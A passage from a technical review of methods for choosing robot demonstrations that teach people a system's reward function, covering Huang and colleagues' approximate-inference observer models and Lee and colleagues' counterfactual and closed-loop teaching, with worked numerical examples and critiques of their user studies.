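- Reward: d = w · μ(ξʷ) − w · μ(ξ), the reward that the observed path gives up under the candidate weights. This describes an observer who has trouble comparing totals that are close together.
- Euclidean: d = (1/T) Σ ‖sₜʷ − sₜ‖, the average gap between the car's positions on the two paths over T time steps. This describes an observer who confuses paths that look alike.
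- Strategy: d = 0 if both paths follow the same strategy, and infinity otherwise. This observer treats every merge in front as the same.

The two effects are the same for the strategy measure, because e^(−λd) is 1 when the distance is zero and 0 when it is infinite. The two-by-three design therefore contains five different models. Exact inference is the deterministic reward model with τ = 0.

### One update in numbers

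Suppose the car speeds up and merges in front of another vehicle. An observer considers four candidates and gives each a probability of 25 per cent before the merge. These figures are invented to show how the models differ.

| Candidate | Path it would produce | Average gap to the observed path | Reward the observed path gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true weights) | The observed path | 0 m | 0 |
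| B | Merges in front, slightly further ahead | 0.5 m | 0.3 |
| C | Merges in front, much further ahead | 3 m | 1.5 |
| D | Brakes and merges behind, but only just prefers this | 8 m | 0.1 |

For the probabilistic Euclidean model with λ = 0.5 per metre, the four likelihoods are e⁰ = 1, e^(−0.25) = 0.78, e^(−1.5) = 0.22 and e^(−4) = 0.02. Dividing each by their sum, 2.02, gives the new probabilities. The other rows use τ = 1 metre for the Euclidean measure, and τ = 0.5 and λ = 2 for the reward measure.

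| Model of the observer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward, deterministic | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| Reward, probabilistic | 41% | 23% | 2% | 34% |
| Euclidean, deterministic | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Euclidean, probabilistic | 49% | 39% | 11% | 1% |
| Strategy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |

The models differ most on D. A car with D's weights would have braked where this one accelerated. Under the reward models, D is still quite plausible because merging in front would have earned it only slightly less reward than braking. The Euclidean and strategy models nearly rule D out because its path is so different from the one shown.

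Seeing the same example again changes nothing under a deterministic model, but under the probabilistic Euclidean model the likelihoods multiply a second time and the probability of A rises from 49 to 60 per cent.

All of this depends on τ and λ, which Huang and colleagues did not fit to human data. They reasoned that people can learn from examples but need more than one or two. They therefore chose the value, from the powers of ten between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵, that made the algorithm select the largest number of distinct examples, provided that the examples after the first raised the probability of the true weights by at least 0.1. Huang later simulated observers for whom this guess was wrong. When observers were twice as reluctant to discard candidates as the algorithm assumed, they learned almost nothing from any sequence, but when they were half as reluctant, they learned well from nearly all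 the sequences chosen for approximate observers.

### Choosing up to ten examples

The car always drives optimally for its own weights, so the algorithm chooses only the situations. Like Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm, it is greedy, at each step adding the situation that most raises the probability the modelled observer assigns to the true weights. It stops after ten examples, or earlier if no further example would raise that probability.

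This procedure is provably near-optimal for the deterministic models if the observer starts with equal belief in every candidate. The remaining candidates are then equally likely, so the probability of the true weights is one divided by the number of candidates left. Maximising that probability means ruling out as many candidates as possible. An example rules out the same candidates wherever it appears in the sequence, but only those not already ruled out count, so its contribution can only shrink as the sequence grows. The 63 per cent guarantee from the previous section therefore applies.

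The guarantee covers the number of candidates ruled out, not the observer's final belief, and the difference can be large. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 candidates. If the best ten examples would rule out all 999 wrong ones, greedy choice might rule out only about two thirds of them. The observer would then give the true weights a probability of less than 1 per cent, whereas the best ten examples would have made the observer certain of them. No such proof exists for the probabilistic models.

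### The relation to maximum-entropy IRL

The probabilistic reward model closely resembles a widely used method for learning from imperfect demonstrators. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people tend towards paths with more reward without always taking the best one:

P(ξ | w) = e^(w · μ(ξ)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of e^(w · μ) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Ziebart and colleagues used the model to learn route preferences from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. In their setting, the driver is imprecise. In the setting of Huang and colleagues, the car drives perfectly and the observer is imprecise, but the same exponential appears:

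e^(−λd) = e^(λ w · μ(ξ)) / e^(λ w · μ(ξʷ))

Huang and colleagues call the two models equivalent. When the weights are fixed, both denominators are constant, so the models give the same odds between any two paths, and therefore the same distribution over paths, apart from the scale factor λ.

But the denominators matter when an observer infers weights, because the observer is comparing different candidates for the same path. Suppose the observed path is by far the best under candidate X, but under candidate Y it ties for best with nine others and all the rest are far worse. The formula without Z(w) gives a likelihood of 1 in both cases, so the path does not favour either candidate. The maximum-entropy formula gives about 1 for X and 0.1 for Y, so the observer's odds of X over Y should rise about tenfold. Huang and colleagues found that adding the normalising term made very little difference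 in their experiments, and they left it out.

Both methods assign probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate why with three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch. A model that assigns probabilities action by action gives the separate route 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, because those two count as a single option at the first fork. A model of whole paths gives each route a third.

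### Which model taught people best

In simulation, the sequences built for a Euclidean observer also taught most of the other kinds of observer fairly well. Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 30 who could not name the car's two possible goals at the end, which left 161. Each participant saw the examples chosen for one of six observer models, either exact inference or one of the five approximate ones.

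The test had six new situations, one for each strategy in the merging, braking and tailgating classes. In each, participants saw four possible paths, two for each strategy, and picked the one that best matched the car's driving style. They also rated their confidence in each path from 1 to 7. The score for a situation was the participant's confidence if the choice was correct, and the negative of that number if it was wrong. Someone who guessed every time with a confidence of 4 would average −2.

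The measure of distance mattered somewhat (p = 0.07), with Euclidean distance best and reward distance worst. Deterministic and probabilistic models did about equally well. The deterministic Euclidean model produced the highest scores, significantly higher than those for exact inference (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did not do much better than exact inference, even though they showed more examples. Across all conditions, the number of examples was almost uncorrelated with the score (r = 0.03).

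Huang and colleagues plotted the average scores but did not give the exact values. The axis of their graph ends at 1.5, so even the best group scored far below the maximum of 7. They also picked the best of five models from the results and then tested its advantage on the same data, which makes the statistical significance less secure. A simple correction for five comparisons would raise the p-value from 0.025 to 0.125.

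The result fits the idea that people judge a driving style by what they see. A participant who watches a car pass close to another vehicle probably doesn't calculate what each candidate would have gained by leaving more room. Strategy distance may have done worse because it ignores the difference between a close merge and a generous one, which give very different impressions of the driver.

Another 33 people, 28 of whom passed the attention check, saw the car drive in eight randomly chosen situations, as if they had ridden along. On average, fewer than three of eight random situations would involve any interaction with the other vehicle. People shown the deterministic Euclidean examples scored higher than this baseline group, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.23). People shown the single example chosen for exact inference seemed to do worse than those shown random driving.

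Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 random sequences, ranked them by how well they would teach an exact observer, and used the middle one to avoid an unusually lucky or unlucky sequence. But an exact observer learns well from almost any eight situations, so that ranking may not have separated good sequences from bad ones.

### Seeing one strategy without its opposite

Huang and colleagues found that participants tended to do well on test questions about strategies they had already seen. Participants who had seen only one strategy in a class did worse on the opposite strategy than those who had seen neither. For example, after watching the car merge in front, they tended to expect it always to merge in front.

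To measure this, Huang and colleagues counted the helpful examples for each test question and subtracted the misleading ones. If a participant has seen two merges in front and none behind, the count is +2 for a question where the car merges in front and −2 for one where it merges behind. This count correlated strongly with the average scores (r = 0.83). They devised it after seeing the data, so they needed a new experiment to confirm the correlation.

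They therefore changed the algorithm to maximise

P(w* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) + ν · (number of strategies shown)

The weight ν stays at zero until further examples barely raise the probability of the true weights. The algorithm then adds examples of the missing strategies, choosing the most informative situation for each. *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, an earlier workshop paper by Huang, Held and colleagues, proposed combining an observer model with coverage of strategies in this way.

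The new experiment had 63 participants, 53 of whom passed the attention check. One group saw the deterministic Euclidean examples with the missing strategies added. The other saw one randomly chosen situation for each of the eight strategies, including two for the class without interaction. Huang and colleagues compared both groups with the participants from the earlier experiments.

| Comparison of scores | p |
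|---|---|
| Deterministic Euclidean against exact inference | 0.025 |
| Deterministic Euclidean against random situations | 0.23 |
| Random with all strategies against random situations | 0.159 |
| Deterministic Euclidean with all strategies against random situations | 0.049 |

Only the combination of the observer model and full coverage beat randomly chosen examples, and it barely reached significance (p = 0.049). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for the number of tests, and the result would not remain significant after any correction. They also did not report a direct test between the two groups that saw every strategy, so it is unclear how much the observer model adds once people have seen every strategy.

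The evidence for coverage is also weaker than it seems. Huang and colleagues report its overall effect as F = 1.82 with p = 0.07, but an F of 1.82 corresponds to a p of about 0.18. The reported values are consistent only if 1.82 is a t value.

An observer who infers reward weights and then plans with them should not need to see every strategy. The observer could watch the car merge in front of another car a few times and work out when the gap becomes too small and the car will drop behind. But Huang and colleagues suggest that people may partly copy what they have seen, as in imitation learning, or first guess the car's strategy and then fill in the details.

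The journal version, *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2019), proposes a stronger model of the observer, which Huang also describes in the dissertation. The model scores each possible path in a new situation on its likelihood under the observer's beliefs about the weights, and on its similarity to paths the car took in situations of the same class. It uses the lower of the two scores, so the observer expects a path only if both are high.

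Huang compared the models' predictions with the confidence ratings from the experiments. The correlation was between 0.34 and 0.40 for the approximate-inference models, 0.40 for similarity alone and between 0.40 and 0.61 for the combination. But the same ratings had first suggested that coverage matters, and Huang did not test whether examples chosen with the combined model teach new participants better.

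### Features the observer overlooks

All the models assume that the observer pays attention to the same features as the car. Huang tested simulated observers who ignored acceleration or turning, and they learned much less. An exact observer missing one of these features usually ruled out the correct weights, because half of the chosen examples showed a path that was optimal only with that feature. The deterministic Euclidean examples were slightly more robust than the rest.

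When the simulated observers ignored acceleration, the results resembled those of the human participants. Huang suggests that people may not have noticed the car's acceleration because they watched it on video and could not feel it. Observers who considered an extra feature that the car ignored still learned well, although Huang counted them as successful whatever weight they gave that feature.

The method also requires the car to act optimally for some set of weights, and a policy trained by trial and error may not. For such policies, Huang and other co-authors instead show critical states, where the choice of action matters most.

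### Candidates sampled only once

Huang and colleagues drew their 1,000 candidate weight vectors at random before the first example and kept the same set throughout. With five features, this sample is about as dense as a grid with four values for each weight. If the examples rule out all but a few candidates, the algorithm can no longer detect whether the observer still confuses the true weights with others between the sampled points. Lee and colleagues objected in 2022 that the method is therefore sensitive to the initial sample and may converge more slowly on the car's true weights.

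Refreshing the candidates also means that the proof that greedy choice is near-optimal no longer applies. The proof assumes that the observer's candidates never change, because only then does an example rule out the same ones whenever it appears. Lee and colleagues accepted this in 2024 and modelled the observer with a particle filter, which draws new candidates near the ones that remain plausible. Narayan later used the same kind of model to plan a fixed sequence of lessons.

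## Demonstrations chosen to contradict what the observer expects

At the robotics conference IROS in October 2022, Lee and colleagues presented a method that draws new samples of the observer's possible beliefs after every demonstration. For each sample, it predicts which path the observer would expect the agent to take on a given map and searches for a map where the agent takes a different one. The observer should learn more from a demonstration that contradicts more of these plausible expectations.

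Part of the case for these demonstrations comes from education research. Lee and colleagues cite Reiser, who suggested that teachers should sometimes present something that conflicts with what learners believe, so that the learners have to revise the belief.

### The second mud demonstration

An observer who sees a robot take two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud can tell that the penalty for crossing mud is at least as high as the penalty for two steps, but not exactly how high it is. Lee and colleagues follow this demonstration with a map where two patches of mud make the detour four steps longer than the direct route, which crosses mud once. An observer who thinks the mud penalty is high will expect the robot to take the detour again. Instead, it takes the direct route, because the penalty is 3 for crossing mud and 4 for four extra steps.

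If the direct route takes n steps, its counts for mud, recharging and steps are (1, 0, n), and the counts for the detour are (0, 0, n + 4). The difference is (1, 0, −4). The robot preferred the direct route, so

w_mud − 4·w_step ≥ 0, or w_mud ≥ 4·w_step

Both weights are negative, so the inequality means that mud costs at most as much as four steps. Together, the two demonstrations bracket the cost:

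4·w_step ≤ w_mud ≤ 2·w_step

The true cost of three steps lies in the middle. On the sphere of possible weights, the wedge left after the first demonstration shrinks from about 7.4 to 3.5 per cent of the surface.

The second demonstration is informative mainly because of the first. A demonstration's gain is the area of the possible weights before it divided by the area after it, so a demonstration that rules out nothing, such as a repeat of an earlier one, has a gain of 1. If the observer assumes from the outset that the robot dislikes extra steps, showing the one-patch map first has a gain of 6.8, and the two-patch map then has a gain of 2.1. If the robot shows the two-patch map first, that map's gain is less than 1.1, because an observer with no strong views about mud already expects the direct route. The one-patch map then has a gain of about 13. Both orders leave the same weights.

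### Alternatives one action away

Standard IRL may never compare the direct route with the detour that the observer expected. Each alternative it considers changes one action in the demonstration and then follows the robot's optimal policy. Lee and colleagues show two such alternatives for the two-patch map, and neither is the complete detour. One of them first avoids mud and later crosses it. No set of weights in the delivery domain would produce that path, because a mud penalty large enough to make the robot go around the mud the first time would also make it do so the second time.

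A wider barrier shows how much information can be lost this way. Suppose the mud is three squares wide, and the direct route crosses its left-hand square, next to a wall. Going around the mud on the right would take six extra steps, so the robot goes straight through. To generate an alternative, standard IRL makes the robot step one square to the right. From there, completing the detour would still take four more steps than crossing the mud, so the robot's own policy crosses. The resulting path also crosses the mud once but takes two more steps than the direct route, so comparing the two shows only that w_step ≤ 0.

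All the other one-action alternatives on this map also cross the mud, so none of them limits how bad the mud can be. But an observer who believed that mud was as bad as twenty steps would have expected the full detour, and the robot's behaviour would have shown them that w_mud ≥ 6·w_step. Standard IRL therefore underestimates how informative this demonstration is. The error depends on the map. If the mud is narrower, one sidestep can bring the robot close enough to the edge for its own policy to complete the detour, and standard IRL then gives the same inequality that the observer learned.

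Standard IRL can also overrate a demonstration by giving credit for comparisons that the observer never makes. Suppose the robot walks past a charging station two squares off its route. A trip there and back would take four extra steps for a reward of 3.5, so the robot does not go. This trip is one of the one-action alternatives, because after a single step towards the station, the robot's policy would continue there and recharge. Under standard IRL, the demonstration therefore implies that recharging is worth at most four steps. An observer who never considered that the robot might detour to recharge sees it taking the shortest route and learns nothing about recharging.

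Changing several actions at once would produce more of the paths that people imagine. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) rejected this option in *Counterfactual Examples for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper that set out the method before the experiment, because the number of alternatives grows exponentially. There are roughly Aⁿ alternatives times the path length, where A is the number of actions and n the number of changes. With six actions and a path of seven steps, one change gives 42 alternatives and four changes give 9,072, many of which produce looser inequalities than a single change does.

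### Alternatives drawn from the observer's beliefs

Lee and colleagues instead start from a set of weights v that the observer might have in mind. They compute the whole path that the robot would take from the same starting point if v were its true weights, and compare the demonstration with that path:

BEC_CF(ξ | v) = { w : w · (μ* − μᵥ) ≥ 0 }

Here μ* stands for the feature counts of the demonstrated path and μᵥ for those of the path that is optimal under v. The subscript CF stands for "counterfactual". The formula differs from the one for standard IRL only in where the alternative comes from.

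On the two-patch map, an observer who thinks mud is as bad as six steps expects the detour, and the formula yields w_mud ≥ 4·w_step. If the observer instead thinks mud is as bad as two and a half steps, they expect the direct route, which the robot takes. μ* and μᵥ are then equal, so the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0 and the demonstration rules out nothing.

When the observer expects a different path from the one the robot takes, the inequality rules out the belief v that led to that expectation, unless the two paths earn the same under v. Otherwise the expected path earns more under v, so v · (μ* − μᵥ) is negative, which violates the inequality. The robot's true weights always satisfy it, because under them no path earns more than the demonstrated one. Except in a tie, each wrong expectation therefore removes at least one false belief, and usually many similar ones.

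### How the algorithm chooses

The algorithm needs a set B of the weights that the observer considers possible. B may be the whole sphere. In their experiment, Lee and colleagues started with the half of the sphere on which steps have a negative weight, on the assumption that people expect efficiency. The algorithm then repeats six steps:

1. Draw a fixed number of weight vectors from B. The workshop paper suggests choosing each one as far as possible from those already drawn, so that they cover B evenly.
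2. For every map and starting point in the domain, compute the path that the robot would take under each sampled vector.
3. Compare each of these expected paths with the path the robot actually takes, and write down the resulting inequality.
4. For each possible demonstration, add its inequalities to those that already define B, and measure the area that would remain.
5. Show the demonstration with the largest gain, which is the area before it divided by the area after it.
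6. Replace B with the smaller set and draw a new sample.

When several paths are equally good under a sampled belief, the workshop paper assumes that the observer expects the one that earns the most under the robot's true weights. This makes the estimate cautious, because an observer who is undecided between the detour and the direct route counts as having predicted the robot correctly.

The algorithm should stop when no demonstration would shrink B further. At that point the gain, which is the ratio of B's areas before and after a demonstration, is 1. The 2022 pseudocode instead continues until the gain is 0, which this ratio can never reach. The workshop paper measured the gain as the difference between the two areas, for which 0 would be correct, so the error is probably left over from that version. In his thesis, Lee added a check that rejects demonstrations with a gain of 1 but didn't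 change the loop's condition, so a program that followed the pseudocode exactly would never finish.

Lee justifies the switch from a difference in area to a ratio with the example of a long, narrow set of weights that a demonstration shortens. The observer learns a lot about one weight, but the difference in area is tiny because the set was already narrow. The argument is sound, but the switch does not change which demonstration the algorithm picks. At a given step, every candidate starts from the same area, so the candidate that leaves the smallest area has both the largest ratio and the largest difference. The choice of measure matters only when gains from different steps are compared, or when a rule requires some percentage of the best gain.

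This requires planning a path for every sampled belief on every map. Lee and colleagues could do so because their grids were small enough to list every possible demonstration. For larger or continuous environments, Lee proposes generating suitable maps on demand, perhaps by searching for one that would convey a particular inequality.

### Two weights at a time

The demonstration with the largest gain may give information about several weights at once. For example, a robot's choice to cross mud to reach a charging station depends on the weights for mud, recharging and steps, and the observer has to separate their effects. Lee and colleagues therefore added feature scaffolding, which limits the early demonstrations to a few features. They could not start with a single weight, because behaviour shows only how weights compare with one another.

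In the delivery domain, the sequence begins with trade-offs between mud and steps, then moves to trade-offs between recharging and steps, and ends with demonstrations that involve all three. At each stage, the algorithm discards every demonstration that would reveal anything about a hidden feature. It then uses the counterfactual method to choose among the rest until none of them adds anything, and moves on to the next stage.

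The algorithm lists all the inequalities that demonstrations in the domain could produce, counts how often each feature appears, and hides the rarest feature first. Steps appear in almost every inequality, so they are a convenient unit for measuring the other features.

The number of stages grows quickly with the number of features, because the algorithm goes through every pair, then every group of three, and so on. Three features need at most four stages, but ten could need up to 1,013. Lee acknowledges that the procedure is exponential and leaves a more efficient one to future work.

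### How hard a prediction is for a particular observer

Lee and colleagues also changed how they measure the difficulty of a test question. In 2021 they used the area of the BEC. The new measure is the overlap between the BEC and B, which is how many of the weights the observer still considers possible lead to the correct prediction. The smaller the overlap, the harder the question.

The two mud maps show how much this can change. The figures below are the share of weights under which the robot takes its actual path, calculated from the inequalities above.

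| Weights the observer considers possible | One-patch map | Two-patch map |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sphere (the measure of 2021) | 7% | 46% |
| All weights with the correct signs | 30% | 84% |
| Those left after the one-patch demonstration | 100% | 47% |

Under the old measure, the one-patch map is a much harder question than the two-patch map. But someone who has just watched the robot go around a single patch would find the one-patch map trivial and do little better than chance on the two-patch map.

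The last figure in the table is also the reciprocal of the two-patch demonstration's gain, since 1 divided by 0.47 is 2.1. A demonstration rules out the weights that predicted the wrong path, and an observer using those weights would have made a mistake if the same map had been a test question. So the algorithm always shows the path that, by its own measure, the observer would have found hardest to predict. In practice the calculations for demonstrations and test questions differ slightly, because for test questions Lee and colleagues add the inequalities from standard IRL to those from the sampled beliefs, in case the sample misses a reasonable alternative.

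### The study of 2022

Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people online through Prolific and assigned 54 to each of four conditions. Half of the participants saw demonstrations chosen by the counterfactual method, and the other half saw ones chosen by the 2021 method, which relies on one-action alternatives. Within each half, one group received feature scaffolding and the other did not. Lee and colleagues later excluded four participants as outliers.

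Participants worked through three domains: the delivery domain, one with two kinds of tile that carried different penalties for the robot, and one where a skateboard or a marked path reduced the penalty for each step. They watched five demonstrations in each of the first two and seven in the third, the numbers the full method needed. In all four conditions the demonstrations favoured similar, uncluttered maps and left the same area of possible weights, so an ideal learner would have finished with the same knowledge in each.

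The overlap measure sorted the test maps well by difficulty. Participants predicted the best path on 86 per cent of the easy maps, 71 per cent of the medium ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones, and they were less confident on harder maps. This does not show that overlap is a better measure than the area it replaced, which had produced a similar spread in 2021. Lee and colleagues did not compare the two on the same maps. They also rated all the maps for one imaginary observer, who knew the sign of every weight and nothing else. The measure's main attraction is that it can adapt to what a given person believes, but the study did not use it that way.

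On easy maps, participants who had seen the counterfactual method's demonstrations did worse than those who had seen the 2021 method's, with 83 per cent correct against 90 per cent (p = 0.002). On hard maps they did better, with 44 per cent against 37 per cent (p = 0.048). Across all maps, the two methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.49).

Participants also rated the counterfactual demonstrations as more mentally demanding (p = 0.03), replayed them slightly more often, and spent about a fifth longer on each test map, but did not rate them as significantly more informative (p = 0.08).

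### Where the loss on easy maps came from

The averages for the two methods hide a large difference between the two groups that saw counterfactual demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Easy maps | Hard maps | All maps | Mental effort (median, out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, with feature scaffolding | 91% | 45% | 68% | 3 |
| Counterfactual, without it | 75% | 42% | 63% | 2 |
| Method of 2021, with feature scaffolding | 88% | 35% | 66% | 2 |
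| Method of 2021, without it | 91% | 39% | 67% | 2 |

The loss on easy maps came entirely from the group without feature scaffolding, whose score of 75 per cent was significantly below each of the other three. The group that saw the complete method did as well on easy maps as any other group. It also had the highest scores on hard maps and overall, although Lee and colleagues note that those advantages were not statistically significant.

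Feature scaffolding raised performance by 16 percentage points on easy maps under the counterfactual method but lowered it by three points under the older one. Lee and colleagues concluded that scaffolding had no effect because its average effect across both methods was not significant (p = 0.18), and they suggest that three features may be too few to need it. A fairer reading is that introducing features gradually mattered a great deal when the algorithm always chose the largest gain, but made little difference when the sequence already began with simpler demonstrations.

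The weak group differed from the others in a second way. Without feature scaffolding, the counterfactual method needed fewer demonstrations to reach the final area, but Lee and colleagues wanted every condition to show the same number. So in the delivery and skateboard domains, they had the algorithm pick a demonstration with 70 per cent of the largest gain instead of the best one. The study did not test the unmodified algorithm without feature scaffolding in these two domains.

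This rule should have made the sequence gentler, so it is unlikely to explain why the group did badly. But it may not have slowed the sequence much. Suppose the best demonstration would shrink the area tenfold, leaving 10 per cent. If the rule applies to the ratio, as the algorithm's definition of gain suggests, the replacement shrinks the area sevenfold, leaving about 14 per cent. If gain were a difference instead, the replacement would remove 63 per cent of the area, leaving 37 per cent.

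### Too large a surprise

Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations were hard to understand because they differed too much from what participants expected. In their 2024 paper, they say the sequence moved too quickly past the early concepts. Easy maps mostly test the early demonstrations, and hard maps mostly test the later ones. In the new design, each demonstration conveys only one new inequality, such as a lower limit on the penalty for mud first and an upper limit later. Lee concludes in the thesis that a good demonstration should differ "just enough" from what the observer expects.

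The pattern across the four groups fits this account. The algorithm took its largest steps where nothing restricted its choice, and that is where people failed on easy maps. But the comparison cannot separate the size of the surprise from the number of weights involved, because feature scaffolding makes each demonstration concern fewer features, which also limits how much it can reveal. A demonstration that overturns a firm belief about mud alone might be easy to understand. Testing this would require varying the gain while holding the number of features constant.

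It would also have to test people earlier. Participants took the test only after the last demonstration, so their low scores on easy maps could mean either that they never understood the first demonstrations or that they understood them and then lost track.

Lee later raised another possibility, that participants copied the demonstrations they remembered best. The counterfactual method improved performance on the hard maps but worsened it on the easy ones, even though an observer who had narrowed down the weights enough to solve the hard maps should find the easy ones simple. Copying the most recent demonstrations could produce this pattern. In 2019, Lage and colleagues had found that some people reconstruct a policy by imitation and others by inferring rewards, even within the same domain. But imitation alone does not explain the difference between the methods. The 2021 sequences also ended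 with their most informative demonstrations, so participants in those groups had equally demanding examples fresh in their minds.

Any explanation also has to account for differences between domains. When Lee reanalysed the data, only the skateboard domain showed a significant effect in either direction. In that domain, the counterfactual method scored 59 per cent on easy maps against 77 for the older method, and 49 per cent on hard maps against 27. The overall averages imply that the two methods performed about equally well in the other two domains, at around 95 per cent on easy maps and 42 per cent on hard ones. The difference in rated effort was significant only in the tiles domain. Because the two effects appeared in different domains, it is not clear that better predictions required more effort, although the pooled results suggest this.

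In the skateboard domain, observers had to add up the whole journey with and without the skateboard to decide whether it was worth fetching, whereas they could judge the effect of mud locally. Each move in this version also counted as walking, riding or following the path, each with its own negative weight, and Lee found that people struggled to work out even the signs of these weights. An observer who thinks that riding is rewarding in itself will misread every later comparison. Contradicting an observer's expectations may help most in such a domain, where the trade-offs are hard to guess, but the risk that a surprising demonstration only confuses the observer may also be greatest there.

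More recent methods also choose demonstrations based on what the observer believes. One method, published in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), improved simulated users' learning, but its developers had not yet tested it on people. Narayan aimed a fixed sequence of lessons at misconceptions that learners were likely to share. In *PPS*, Qian, Huang and Unhelkar object that most methods give every user the same summary, and they propose personalised summaries instead.

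The 2022 sequences were open to that objection because they followed the beliefs of a modelled observer who absorbed every inequality as soon as the robot had shown it, and the algorithm could not detect when a real person did not. Someone who missed the point of the one-patch demonstration, and still thinks that mud carries no penalty, will expect the robot to walk straight through on the two-patch map, which it does. The algorithm then records that the observer knows an upper limit on the penalty for mud, but the person has seen nothing surprising and still does not know that there is a penalty.

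## Testing the observer and choosing the next demonstration from the answers

An observer who missed the point of the one-patch demonstration would predict the wrong path on a similar map. In 2024, Lee and colleagues described a method that shows a few demonstrations, tests the observer with such predictions, and uses the answers to decide what to show next. They call this closed-loop teaching, as opposed to open-loop teaching, where the sequence is fixed in advance.

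An observer who misses the lesson of one demonstration in a fixed sequence can also draw false conclusions from later ones, because observers interpret each demonstration using what they learned from earlier ones. Suppose the robot passes a charging station that it could reach only by crossing mud once and taking two extra steps. The trip would cost 5 for a reward of 3.5, so the robot does not go. An observer who still thinks that mud is free sees the robot turn down a recharge to save two steps, and concludes that recharging is worth at most two steps. This false conclusion will lead to wrong predictions even on maps without mud.

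The 2022 model of the observer could not incorporate a wrong answer. After the one-patch demonstration, it records that the observer knows w_mud ≤ 2·w_step. If the observer then predicts that the robot will walk straight through a single patch, the answer implies w_mud ≥ 2·w_step. Both inequalities hold only if mud is exactly as bad as two steps, and there is no reason to think the observer believes that. Lee (2024) points out in *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations* that a model made only of such inequalities cannot reconcile opposing ones.

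### Many candidate beliefs

Lee and colleagues replaced the inequalities with a particle filter, which represents an uncertain quantity by many samples, called particles. Each particle is a set of reward weights that the observer might have in mind, with a share of the total probability.

Every demonstration still produces inequalities, from comparisons with the paths that the observer may have expected. A wrong test answer produces one more, from a comparison of the observer's path with the robot's. But an inequality no longer deletes the weights that violate it. It changes the particles' shares as follows:

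- If μ · x ≥ 0, multiply the particle's share by 1.
- If μ · x < 0, multiply it by e^(κ μ · x).

Then divide all the shares by their sum. The vector x is the particle, scaled to length one. The vector μ also has length one. It stands at right angles to the boundary of the inequality and points towards the side that fits the demonstration or answer. All particles on that side count equally, because any of them would explain the observed choice. On the other side, the share falls off exponentially with distance from the boundary, following a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is a bell curve wrapped around a sphere. (The printed formula contains a factor of two that would leave a jump at the boundary, but the text makes clear that the two sides should meet there.)

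The constant κ controls how steeply the share falls. Lee set it to 2 after some trials. At that value, even the particle furthest from the boundary keeps 14 per cent of its share relative to particles on the consistent side, so no single demonstration rules out any particle.

Huang's probabilistic models compare paths or their rewards. Lee's filter instead measures the distance between weights, so a candidate set of weights just across the boundary keeps almost all of its probability, even if it would send the robot along a completely different route.

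### One update in numbers

The five particles below are invented. They all give recharging a weight of +3.5 and each step a weight of −1, and differ only in the weight on mud. Each starts with 20 per cent of the belief.

The one-patch demonstration gives w_mud ≤ 2·w_step, so μ = (−1, 0, 2)/√5. A particle with no penalty for mud has the weights (0, 3.5, −1), which become (0, 0.96, −0.27) when scaled to length one. Its μ · x is −0.25, so with κ = 2 the update multiplies its share by e^(−0.49) = 0.61.

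| Weight on mud | Factor from the demonstration | Share after the demonstration | Share after a wrong answer | Share under exact inference, after the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1 | 26% | 19% | 50% |
| −3 (true) | 1 | 26% | 26% | 50% |
| −1 | 0.79 | 21% | 25% | 0% |
| 0 | 0.61 | 16% | 19% | 0% |
| +3 | 0.39 | 10% | 12% | 0% |

In the fourth column, the observer wrongly predicts that the robot will walk straight through a single patch. This answer reverses the direction of μ, so the belief in the first two particles falls. The combined belief in the three particles that predict the straight route rises from 47 to 56 per cent. Under exact inference, the answer would eliminate the only two candidates left.

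### Resampling and resetting

After many updates, a few particles hold nearly all the belief, and computing time is wasted on the rest, whose weights the observer almost certainly does not have in mind. The filter detects this with the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Five equal shares give 5, and the shares after the demonstration in the table give 4.6. When the number falls below a threshold, the filter draws a new set of particles in proportion to their shares and moves each one slightly at random. This concentrates the particles near the likely beliefs.

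Resampling too often crowds the particles into one small region, so if the observer's belief lies elsewhere, the filter can't track it. Lee therefore resamples only below the threshold and adjusts the number of particles according to how spread out the belief is.

Sometimes the particles have gathered around the true weights when the observer gives an answer that contradicts them all. Reweighting then achieves little, because no particles are near the observer's actual belief. Roboticists call a version of this the kidnapped robot problem, in which someone moves a robot without giving it any information about the move. Lee borrowed their remedy. If the particles' shares add up to less than a threshold before they are normalized, the filter scatters new particles evenly over the half of the sphere that fits the answer. It then adds more, drawn from the same flat-and-falling distribution as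 the update.

### Which beliefs to simulate

To choose the next demonstration, the algorithm works out which paths the observer might expect, as in the 2022 method. Planning a path for every particle on every map would keep the person waiting too long, and particles close together usually predict the same path, so the algorithm picks 25 that lie far apart.

It first draws a set of candidate particles, favouring those with large shares. It then picks 25 of them by repeatedly adding the candidate furthest from those already picked. The largest distance from any candidate to its nearest pick is at most twice the smallest that any choice of 25 could achieve.

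Lee also computed the optimal policies for 2,500 points on the sphere in advance, and the program treats each particle as the nearest of these points. The filter can move its particles freely, but its predictions still come from a fixed sample. With three features, the points are only about four degrees apart. With ten features, 2,500 points would be very sparse, and the objection to Huang's fixed candidates would apply again.

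### How a lesson runs

A lesson covers a few related inequalities, such as the lower and upper limits on the penalty for mud. Lee and colleagues call each one a knowledge component, a term from education research for a single thing to be learned. The lesson proceeds as follows:

1. The robot gives demonstrations that convey one new inequality at a time where possible.
2. The observer takes a diagnostic test for each inequality, drawing the path that the robot would take on a new map. These maps look different from the ones in the demonstrations and contain distracting clutter, which makes it harder to succeed by copying.
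3. If the answer is right, the lesson moves on. If it is wrong, the observer sees the correct path next to their own.
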